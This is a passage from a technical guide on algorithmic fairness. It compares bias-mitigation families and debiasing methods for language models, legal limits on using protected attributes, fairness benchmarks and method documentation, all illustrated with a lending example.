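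Monitoring does not change any decisions by itself, but it can show when an earlier intervention has stopped working. A bank that relies on monitoring needs to say in advance who will act on the results and how large a gap must be before they act.

### Finding the source of a disparity

The bank has to know where its disparity comes from to use any of these options well, and that is often difficult. In the classroom exercise, 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course heard a 45-minute lecture with examples of harmful choices at each stage, then worked in groups on a field of their choice. Many could not connect the harm to a plausible cause. The finance group blamed the developers' biases. A group working on child welfare suggested that its tool harmed Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, though that would not produce such a disparity.

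One class is weak evidence about professionals, although Black and colleagues say the result matches their experience with practitioners. A bank can make the task easier by testing one suspected cause at a time. It can retrain the model with a different target, without a doubtful feature or with additional records, and measure how much the gap changes each time.

### Intra-processing as a fourth family

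The gaps in the grouping discussed so far lie mostly before and after modelling, but researchers proposed a fourth family, intra-processing, because of one in the middle. Many organisations now fine-tune a large network that someone else trained on general data, rather than training their own from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the network's training on a smaller dataset for the organisation's own task. Savani and colleagues argued that the existing families suit this situation poorly, because pre-processing and in-processing would require training the whole network again, and post-processing makes no use of its weights, the numbers set by training.

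They define an intra-processing method as one that takes a trained model and a dataset and produces a new model, typically by updating the weights. Their simplest method is random perturbation:

1. Multiply every weight by a random number close to 1.
2. Choose the threshold that gives the best result on validation data.
3. Score the model by its balanced accuracy, or give it zero if the disparity is 0.05 or more.
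4. Repeat many times and keep the model with the best score.

Another method adjusts one layer at a time. A third, adversarial fine-tuning, trains a second network to predict the size of the disparity in each batch of records, which provides a gradient for adjusting the first network.

Savani and colleagues also converted an in-processing method, the adversarial debiasing of Zhang and colleagues, to intra-processing by starting from a trained network and taking smaller training steps. A method's classification as in-processing or intra-processing can therefore depend solely on whether training starts from scratch.

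In tests by Savani and colleagues on four datasets, intra-processing did better than three post-processing methods, sometimes even on the criterion a post-processing method was designed for. The comparison gave intra-processing an advantage because its methods optimised the score used for the ranking, while each post-processing method optimised its own criterion. Cruz and Hardt later found that well-chosen thresholds match other methods, which suggests that this difference explains part of intra-processing's better results, at least on tabular data. Savani and colleagues also found it hard to keep the disparity below the limit on test data when a dataset had few rows.

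*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) treats intra-processing as the part of post-processing that needs some knowledge of the classifier, not as a separate family. One of its examples is the method that relabels the leaves of a decision tree. Under this classification, post-processing again has the broad sense it had in 2010.

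### Prompts, fine-tuning, editing and decoding in language models

Language models have made the fourth label more common but less clear. Such a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If the bank uses one to read applications and write recommendations for its loan officers, the bank can try to reduce bias at several points.

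**Prompts.** The bank can add an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) both call this pre-processing, because a prompt is an input to the model. Unlike a change to the training data, the instruction has to be present every time the model writes a recommendation. Chu and colleagues cite a study in which more concrete instructions led GPT-3 to use gender-neutral pronouns more often, but Gallegos and colleagues cite one in which instructions about diversity or gender equality did not remove bias. Both studies date from 2022, so they are a poor guide to current models.

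**Chain-of-thought prompting** asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a test that Chu and colleagues describe, models assigning a gender to words for occupations tended to follow stereotypes by default, but did so less when they reasoned in steps. Chu and colleagues classify the technique as post-processing, although it also adds text to a prompt. This may be because they see post-processing as especially important for closed models, whose internals users cannot reach, but an ordinary instruction also works on a closed model.

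**Fine-tuning.** The bank can continue training the model on sentences in which it has swapped "he" and "she", or with a fairness penalty added to the loss. Both surveys classify the swapped sentences as pre-processing and the penalty as a change to training. Because the new dataset is usually small, fine-tuning can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. Gallegos and colleagues describe a method that limits this loss by freezing more than 99% of the parameters.

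With **model editing**, the bank can change selected weights directly instead of training the model further. Chu and colleagues cite one method that locates the part of the model's internal representation that carries a stereotype. It then alters the affected layers with a projection, a calculation that removes that part and leaves the rest.

**Decoding.** The bank can also change the token probabilities as the model writes, without changing its weights. DExperts does this with two smaller models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. In its simplest setting, it multiplies each token's probability by the expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are an insult, with a probability of 10%, and a neutral word. If the expert gives the insult 1% and the anti-expert gives it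 20%, the insult's final probability is about 0.4%.

**Rewriting.** Once the text is complete, another program can replace biased wording. Both surveys call this post-processing.

The classifications differ most for techniques that act on a trained model.

| Technique | Chu and colleagues | Gallegos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Pre-processing | Pre-processing |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Post-processing | No separate entry |
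| Fine-tuning with a fairness penalty | In-training | In-training |
| Iterative null-space projection | In-training | Pre-processing |
| Direct changes to weights | Intra-processing | Intra-processing |
| Changes to token probabilities | Intra-processing | Intra-processing |

Iterative null-space projection trains a simple classifier to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal representation, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. The surveys classify it differently because one treats it as an extra module in the model and the other treats it as a change to the representations that later training starts from.

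The definition of intra-processing has also changed. Gallegos and colleagues say they follow Savani and colleagues, but they limit the family to methods that involve no further training or fine-tuning. That would exclude adversarial fine-tuning, one of the methods for which Savani and colleagues introduced the term. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) keeps the older usage, since it proposes pruning or fine-tuning a trained network. Gallegos and colleagues apply their limit inconsistently, because their intra-processing family includes add-on modules that need training. They put other add-on modules under in-training.

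Other sources group interventions in still other ways. Defrance and colleagues report that a survey of language and image models by Bartl and colleagues lists fine-tuning under both intra-processing and post-processing. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) discusses changes to token probabilities under post-processing. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) has an intra-processing category but no separate post-processing category, and describes the two as very similar.

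Some surveys use a different main division. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) separates models that users fine-tune from larger ones that they mainly prompt, which is close to asking what access a bank has. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) sorts methods by whether they work on texts, samples, the model or additional information. It records the stage as one of several other properties, including the types of bias a method addresses and whether it needs the protected attribute.

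These labels don't indicate whether a technique works. Changes to decoding need a way to recognise harmful language, which can itself introduce bias. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which methods that reduced toxicity also made models less likely to produce minority dialects such as African-American English. A bank that filters its model's letters could make them more polite but serve some customers worse, so it should test the output separately for each group.

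If the bank only wants a score or a yes-or-no answer from a language model, it can treat the model like any vendor's scoring system and correct the outputs with thresholds. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes post-processing for closed language models. A written recommendation has no threshold to adjust, and the bank would first have to decide how to measure a disparity between two sets of texts.

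### Whether the grouping should cover more

The three families were arguably only ever meant to cover technical changes to a classifier. Ruggieri and colleagues introduced them in 2010 as ways to build a classifier that doesn't repeat discriminatory decisions, and Caton and Haas explicitly limit their survey to technical approaches. If so, the omission of appeals, human review and smaller loans is not a flaw in the grouping.

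The reply works less well for the choice of target and the choice among trained models. Data scientists make both choices with the same software they use for reweighing, and both change the classifier. Calling a new target pre-processing because it replaces a column in the dataset would group a bank that altered its repayment records with one that chose a better target, and a regulator would judge the two very differently. Choosing among trained models doesn't change the data, the learner or any model's outputs. Collecting new records partly fits pre-processing because it changes the training data, but no algorithm can do it.

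Whether changes to a trained model need a fourth family depends on how broadly one defines post-processing. If it covers everything after training, as Waller and colleagues suggest, it includes editing and decoding, and no fourth family is needed. A separate label is still useful for telling a bank that it needs access to the model's internals. Prompts are hard to classify under either definition, because they change the input to a trained model, not its training data.

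Even the omission of non-technical interventions matters if an organisation treats the three families as its complete list of options. Black and colleagues report that efforts to reduce unfairness in practice often amount to enforcing a somewhat arbitrary metric on an existing system. A bank that works this way might spend months tuning thresholds for group b and never consider letting refused applicants submit their rent records.

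## Choosing an intervention and judging the evidence

An organisation usually has fewer fairness interventions to choose from than a survey of methods suggests, because its purpose, its access to the model and the law rule many of them out. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Which fairness criterion must the decisions meet, and how large a gap is acceptable?
2. Can the organisation change the training data, the learner or only the outputs?
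3. Does it know the protected attribute, A, when it trains the model, when it tests it and when it decides?
4. May it lawfully use A at each of those points?

The choice of fairness criterion comes first because many methods can target only one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) includes an overview of ten methods. Among them, LFR and the prejudice remover can target only demographic parity, while the reductions approach and group-specific thresholds can also target equal error rates. Published comparisons can then help in choosing among the remaining methods.

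### The criterion and its exact formula

An auditor needs a criterion's formula to test a system, because the name alone is ambiguous. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) describes equal opportunity as a comparison of true positive rates, but defines that rate as the share of selected people who deserved selection, which is normally called precision. In the loan example, precision is 68.9% in group a and 64.0% in group b, a gap of five percentage points. The true positive rates are 86.1% and 26.7%, a gap of 59 points. The same bank could pass or fail an "equal opportunity" test depending on which formula the auditor used.

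The size of a gap also depends on the measure. For selection rates of 75% and 12.5%, four measures in use give these values:

| Measure | Value in the loan example | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two rates | 0.625 | 0 |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | 0.17 | 1 |
| Relative gap, as in Calmon and colleagues | 0.83 | 0 |
| Largest relative deviation from the overall rate, as in ABCFair | 0.75 | 0 |

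A limit of 0.1 therefore means little unless the bank also states which measure it applies to. The difference in approval rates is especially misleading when few people are approved. Rates of 5% and 1% differ by only 0.04, but one group is five times as likely to get a loan.

With more than two groups, the bank has to decide which ones to compare. It can check sex and race separately, or check every combination of the two. A model may treat women and men equally, and Black and white applicants equally, but still treat Black women worse. Checking combinations finds this, but the groups are smaller, so their rates are noisier.

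The bank can also set a minimum standard instead of requiring equality. The OxonFair toolkit of Delaney and colleagues supports this, for example by requiring a true positive rate of at least 50% in every group. In the loan example, the bank would keep its rule for group a and lend to everyone in group b with a score of 0.4 or above. Nobody would lose a loan, and accuracy would be 68.6%, compared with 65.1% under exact equal opportunity. The true positive rates would still differ by 29 percentage points, so a minimum suits a bank that cares more about how many creditworthy people it refuses than about equality.

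### Access to the system and to the protected attribute

Once the bank has chosen a criterion, its access and its knowledge of A leave these main options:

| What the bank can change | It can use A for every decision | It can use A only for training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Group-aware model on reweighed or relabelled records | Group-blind model on the same records |
| Learner | Group-aware model with a penalty or constraint | Group-blind model with a penalty or constraint |
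| Outputs only | A threshold for each group | One threshold for everyone, or thresholds based on estimated group membership |

If the bank doesn't know A even for a test sample, it cannot measure any of these gaps and should solve that problem before picking a method.

Access can also be divided between organisations. ABCFair, by Defrance and colleagues, points out that a company supplying corrected data cannot guarantee the fairness of models that others train on it. So even if a supplier says it has "debiased" its data, the bank's own decisions still need testing.

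Computing time can matter too. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the main version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Searching for thresholds is fast with few groups, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added group. On census income data, Delaney and colleagues' search took 0.04 seconds with two groups and 42.9 seconds with five, while Fairlearn's reductions took 20 seconds with two and 47 seconds with five.

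### Lawful use of the protected attribute

Collecting A to test a model, using it in training, and using it to decide about an applicant are separate acts, and permission for one does not imply permission for the others.

EU law treats data on ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age, as "special categories" that organisations may process only in narrow circumstances. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, roughly the organisations that develop them, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the special-category data and delete it once the bias is corrected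 or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

This exception suits changes to the data or the learning algorithm better than group-specific thresholds. A bank using such thresholds must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses them, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. The 2024 wording also covers only providers, so a bank that uses a vendor's system could not rely on the exception.

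The EU revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted the revision in June and describes the changes as more cosmetic than real. *EU AI Act implementation*, a November 2026 commentary by the research project ALFIE, describes delays to some requirements and simpler obligations for smaller organisations. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would also have extended the exception for sensitive data to organisations that use a system and to systems that are not high-risk. Legislators often amend such proposals, so the bank should check this point in the amended Act, not in the proposal or in a summary of the 2024 text. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply while deadlines under the AI Act are delayed.

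Discrimination law can also prohibit treating people differently even when processing their data is permitted. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on statistics. Waller and colleagues explain that direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 includes treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic they are only perceived to have. Thresholds based on an applicant's estimated group may therefore carry much the same legal risk as those based on the recorded group.

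US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, an unjustified unequal effect of a neutral rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending by race, sex and several other characteristics. A lender that sets a separate threshold for each race is plainly exposed to a claim of disparate treatment. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. The legal risk is less clear when a lender uses A only in training. The finished model can treat people with the same features alike, but a claimant could still argue that A shaped it. The investigators who examined Upstart's lending model apparently avoided both uses.

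An April 2025 executive order made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for federal agencies, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending regulation. Such changes weaken one legal reason to correct a disparity but do not relax the ban on disparate treatment. A lender should check the regulation in force and the law of each state where it lends.

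Passing the 80% rule does not prove that a lender complies with the law. Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the rule is an employment guideline that the lending statute does not adopt.

### A lender with a purchased model

Suppose the bank buys its scores from a vendor and wants creditworthy people in both groups to have a similar chance of a loan. Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion that fits this goal. The vendor won't share its training records, so the bank can change only what it does with the scores.

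If the bank may use A for decisions, group-specific thresholds are the natural choice, but a post-processing tool can retrain the model by default. Defrance and colleagues warn in their documentation for Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer that the tool trains the model it receives unless the user sets the "prefit" option. A bank with a purchased model would not want to retrain it and may not be able to.

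A US lender will usually have to choose differently. Its regulation generally bars it from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as the monitoring of mortgage lending. It can still change the threshold for everyone:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (a, b) | 75%, 12.5% | 91.7%, 35% |
| True positive rates (a, b) | 86.1%, 26.7% | 97.2%, 56.7% |
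| Accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Share of loans that default | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The lower threshold narrows the gap in true positive rates from 59 to 41 points, and nobody loses a loan. Accuracy is also higher than under the equal opportunity rule. But the bank makes 690 loans instead of 500 and has 114 more defaults, so it may not be able to afford this unless it makes smaller loans or changes the price. It could also let refused applicants submit further evidence, or ask the vendor for a less discriminatory model.

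In either case, the bank's contract should require the vendor to announce every new version, because a retrained model may produce a different distribution of scores, and thresholds set for the old version would then no longer have the intended effect.

### A hospital that trains its own model

A hospital that builds a model to find patients who need extra care has access to the data, the learner and the outputs. It should begin with the label, since a model that predicts costs can miss patients who received too little care in the past. If the label reflects medical need, equal opportunity is a reasonable criterion, because the main harm is missing a patient who needs help.

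The next step depends on who uses the score. If the programme automatically admits everyone above a cutoff, the hospital can train the most accurate model it can and then consider adjusting the cutoff. If clinicians see the score and decide for themselves, group-specific thresholds have little effect on what they see. Reweighing changes the scores, but then they no longer estimate the probability of need. The hospital should instead start by comparing scores with later need in each group. Where the two disagree, it should check for missing features or too few records. If a gap remains, a penalty on the scores fits better than a rule for yes-or-no decisions, provided the scores stay accurate within each group.

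Under the AI Act, a hospital that develops a system and uses it under its own name counts as the system's provider. If the system is high-risk, the hospital may therefore be able to use the exception for sensitive data. In the US, Narla notes, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act may apply to federally funded health programmes. Neither rule specifies which criterion the hospital should choose.

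### Four comparisons with different designs

Several benchmarks suggest that post-processing is the best family. Two of the most useful are by Cruz and Hardt and by Defrance and colleagues. A third is *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026). Narla tests one post-processing method in several fields. The studies differ in what they compare.

| Study | Pre-processing methods | In-processing methods | Post-processing methods | Data | Criteria |
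|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 datasets | Equalized odds |
| ABCFair, by Defrance and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 datasets | Seven, including parity and equal opportunity |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 datasets | Parity, equal opportunity, equal accuracy |
| Narla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 sources | Parity, equalized odds |

Comparing the accuracy of two "fair" models directly shows little, because they can differ both in the quality of their scores and in the gap they leave between groups. Cruz and Hardt's "unprocessing" removes the second difference by resetting every model's thresholds for accuracy alone. Suppose the bank tries this on a group-aware reweighed model, which has a much smaller gap than the original but an accuracy of 63.6% instead of 70.4%. With thresholds of 0.4 for group a and 0.7 for group b, the reweighed scores give the same 500 loans and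 the same accuracy as the original model, so the two models differed only in where the cutoffs fell.

Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods wherever the software allowed. Including the unmodified learners, this gave 20 combinations, and they trained each with 50 random settings per dataset. They used 60% of the records for training, 20% for selecting the model and its thresholds, and 20% for testing.

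In two of the five main tasks, the most accurate model came from the correlation remover, a pre-processing method that removes the part of each feature linearly related to A. In another, it came from the grid-search version of the reductions approach. With adjusted thresholds, these models matched or beat every other method. Since they still performed best after unprocessing, the fairness methods must have produced better scores, not just a better trade-off. Longer training is one possible reason. The bank can therefore include fairness methods in its search for an accurate model even if it plans to set thresholds afterwards.

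Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They also deliberately left out COMPAS and German credit, two popular datasets that much of the older evidence on fairness methods relies on. COMPAS has serious measurement problems. German credit has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and its encoding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately.

**Scores or decisions.** ABCFair tests ten methods under different requirements, and the methods' ranking depends on those requirements. On a task about public health insurance, the researchers first judged scores by AUROC, the probability that a random person with a positive label scores higher than a random person with a negative one. The unconstrained model reached 81.2%. Group thresholds reached 68.0% to 69.6%, even when the limit on the gap between groups was so loose that the unconstrained model already met it.

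Most of this loss probably comes from the output format. Thresholds return only a yes or no, so they cannot rank two people who both received a yes. In the loan example, replacing the four scores with the bank's original decisions lowers the AUROC from 75.2% to 70.4% without changing any loans.

Thresholds did very well when methods were judged by their decisions. One test required the selection rate of every group by sex, age and race, taken one attribute at a time, to be within 10% of the overall rate. Thresholds achieved 77.5% accuracy, close to the unconstrained model's 78.8%. The reductions approach, the only other method to meet the limit, achieved 49.6%. This test is more relevant to a bank that automates its decisions, and the other test to a hospital whose clinicians read the scores.

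Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 students that had two labels for each student, a person's guess about how the student would do at school and the actual result. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. One small dataset can't establish how common this is, but it shows why a bank whose labels are past approvals should not choose a method by its accuracy on those labels.

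**Synthetic data with privacy protection.** Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on artificial records that resemble real ones. The program that generated them satisfied differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. At a privacy budget of ε, changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 5% at ε = 0.05. The study used twelve budgets, three learners and 20 random repetitions for each of its four datasets. It scored every model by

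S = √(½ × (1 − U)² + ½ × G²)

where U is accuracy or F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate, and G is the gap in selection rates or true positive rates. Lower is better. In each comparison, the best-scoring method represented its family. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons and in-processing in 79.2% of as many.

These comparisons are far from independent, because each set of trained models can count four times, once for each pairing of U and G, and all the comparisons come from four datasets. The average lead was 0.020 over pre-processing and 0.029 over in-processing. Between two models with no gap, a lead of 0.020 would correspond to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy.

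The score also gives heavy weight to small gaps. For accuracy and demographic parity, lending to nobody scores 0.34 and the bank's original rule scores 0.49. Lower is better, so making no loans ranks above the original rule. The ranking is therefore suitable only for someone who agrees with that weighting.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi represented post-processing by the better of two methods and left out a third, calibrated equalized odds. The omission did not favour post-processing, because the family's result is its lowest (best) score, and adding another method could only have lowered it. The more serious problem is that the researchers picked each family's best method after seeing the test results. A bank has to choose beforehand, so its method could turn out worse than the family's best.

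Post-processing may also have had an advantage because it set its rules using real held-out records, while the other families worked with synthetic ones. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the test with privacy-protected records in place of the real ones. However, the percentages apply to noisy synthetic data, from which pre-processing and in-processing have to learn their corrections, so a bank with ordinary records should not expect the same lead. The interventions also did not improve every kind of fairness. Across all of them, the gap in accuracy between groups shrank in only 40% of comparisons and grew by two percentage points on average.

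Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, with two or three learners in each. Two of the evaluations used the same law-school data. With demographic parity as the target, the gap between groups fell in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, and rose in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5.

The failures in the first set look like errors of measurement and procedure. The study measures the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates of any two groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single person could determine the result. With groups of fewer than 30 records excluded, the gap fell in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, Narla had set the thresholds on the same records used to train a random forest, which had memorised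 them. The gap on test data rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but it fell to 0.7 when the thresholds were set on held-out records. Thirty records is still a very small sample, with a margin of error of about 18 points on a rate of 50%.

The increases in the second set were small (one gap went from 1.8 to 1.9 points), and all the gaps stayed below five points. The more serious change was in the number of predicted defaults. In the farm-lending data, boosted trees went from predicting default for about 2% of each type of business to predicting it for 16% to 19%, although only 5% defaulted.

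The same problem appeared on a larger scale in a consumer-lending model. It had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment, the ratio fell to 0.97 because the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. As Narla acknowledges, the adjustment also changed the objective from ordinary to balanced accuracy, so the study can't separate the effects of the fairness constraint and the new objective.

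Narla recommends checking the original gap before applying thresholds, and expects thresholds to help mainly when the gap is above 20 points. The lending model flagged so few people in any group that its original gap was only 2.4 points, which counts as nearly fair by this test, but the ratio would have revealed the disparity. A bank that follows the advice should check both the gap and the ratio, along with the overall rate before and after the change.

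### How a family's rank depends on its members

A statement such as "post-processing beats pre-processing" describes the particular methods that someone tested and assigned to those categories. Applying Angelozzi and Arcolezi's score to accuracy and the gap in selection rates in the loan example shows how easily the ranking can change.

| Method | Family | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) | Score |
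|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, group-blind | Pre-processing | 70.4% | 62.5 | 0.489 |
| Massaging, group-aware | Pre-processing | 68.6% | 40.0 | 0.360 |
| Reweighing, group-aware | Pre-processing | 63.6% | 1.7 | 0.258 |
| Reject-option rule, margin of 0.1 | Post-processing | 63.6% | 1.7 | 0.258 |
| Parity thresholds | Post-processing | 63.8% | 0 | 0.256 |

The two families are practically tied if we compare their best methods, but post-processing is far ahead if we compare their averages, with 0.257 against 0.369. If the study tests only group-blind reweighing, post-processing's lead grows to 0.233, and almost all of that lead comes from using A.

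The published comparisons have the same problem. LFR is the only pre-processing method that appears in all three studies that compare families, and it lost a lot of accuracy in each. Alves and colleagues classify it as a hybrid. If Cruz and Hardt had done the same, their only pre-processing method would have been the correlation remover, which produced the most accurate model in two of five tasks.

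ABCFair includes a second method that learns fair representations, LAFTR, which uses an adversary. Defrance and colleagues classify LAFTR as in-processing and LFR as pre-processing. In one comparison of scores, LAFTR reached an AUROC of 74.6% and LFR 63.0%. Classifying LAFTR as pre-processing instead would make that family look better without any new experiment.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi's study tested two in-processing methods, both versions of the reductions approach, so their figure of 79.2% is evidence only about that approach on private synthetic data. They did not test adversarial debiasing or the covariance constraint. A reader using a benchmark should look up the result for the specific method, criterion and use of A, and ignore the family averages.

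### What to record instead of a label

Documentation tends to be most complete where it is least useful. In their work on BiMi Sheets, Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of 20 methods in five toolkits for eight characteristics. Counting the entries they could not find gives this picture:

| Characteristic | Methods for which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Stage in the pipeline | 0 |
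| Implementation constraints | 0 |
| Compatible models | 1 |
| Fairness criterion | 3 |
| Compatible datasets | 4 |
| General approach | 5 |
| Whether the method guarantees fairness | 5 |
| Which kinds of groups it can handle | 13 |

The documentation gave every method's stage, which is what the family label describes. For reweighing in AIF360, it omitted the general approach, the kinds of groups, the guarantee and the criterion. This count of what the documentation provided is generous, because it includes information that only an expert could deduce from the text.

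A BiMi Sheet is a short standard form for one implementation of a method. It lists the name, version, licence, type of intervention, place in the pipeline, compatible models, fairness criterion, software requirements and the datasets the implementation has been tested on. It also records whether the method comes with a guarantee, an adjustable strength without a guarantee, or neither. Free text can add important detail, such as the note in the sheet for optimized pre-processing that the guarantee applies to the dataset and not to the model's decisions.

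A standard form doesn't prevent mistakes. The sheet for the disparate impact remover describes the method as changing labels, although the method changes features. A BiMi Sheet also describes a method in general, so a reviewer can't learn from it what a particular bank did. The bank should add the settings it chose, when it uses A and on what legal basis, which records it used, and the results for each group. It should keep the family label as one entry among the others.

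A short record for two interventions in the loan example could look like this:

| | Reweighing | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Pre-processing | Post-processing |
| Software | AIF360 0.6.1 | Fairlearn 0.11.0, with "prefit" on |
| What changes | Sample weights: 0.8 and 1.3 for repayers and defaulters in group a, 1.6 and 0.743 in group b | Group a: lend at 0.8, and to a random 4% at 0.6. Group b: lend at 0.4 or above |
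| What stays the same | Features, labels and the 0.5 threshold | The model and its scores |
| Access needed | Training records and a learner that accepts weights | Scores, groups and outcomes of past borrowers |
| Use of A | To calculate weights, as a model input and for testing | To set thresholds, for every decision and for testing |
| Legal basis for each use of A | To be completed before use | To be completed before use |
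| Criterion | Demographic parity | Demographic parity |
| Guarantee | Equal base rates in the weighted data, none for decisions | Equal selection rates on the records used to set the rule, none for new applicants |
| Meaning of the score | No longer the chance of repayment | Still the chance of repayment |
| Randomness in decisions | None | Lottery for 250 people in group a; store each draw |
| Selection rates (a, b), before | 75%, 12.5% | 75%, 12.5% |
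| Selection rates (a, b), after | 33.3%, 35% | 35%, 35% |
| True positive rates (a, b), after | 44.4%, 56.7% | 46.1%, 56.7% |
| Accuracy, before and after | 70.4%, 63.6% | 70.4%, 63.8% |
| Records behind these figures | The same 1,000 used to set the weights; test on new records still to come | The same 1,000 used to set the thresholds; test on new records still to come |
| How to undo it | Retrain without weights | Return to 0.5 for everyone |

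The record needs a review date and a trigger for an earlier review. Narla's monitor could serve as the trigger. At each check, it adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 percentage points to a running total, and it raises an alarm once the total passes 10 points. A bank using it would notice a moderate gap that persists as well as a sudden large one. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, so the bank should first run it on its own past decisions to see how often it raises false alarms.
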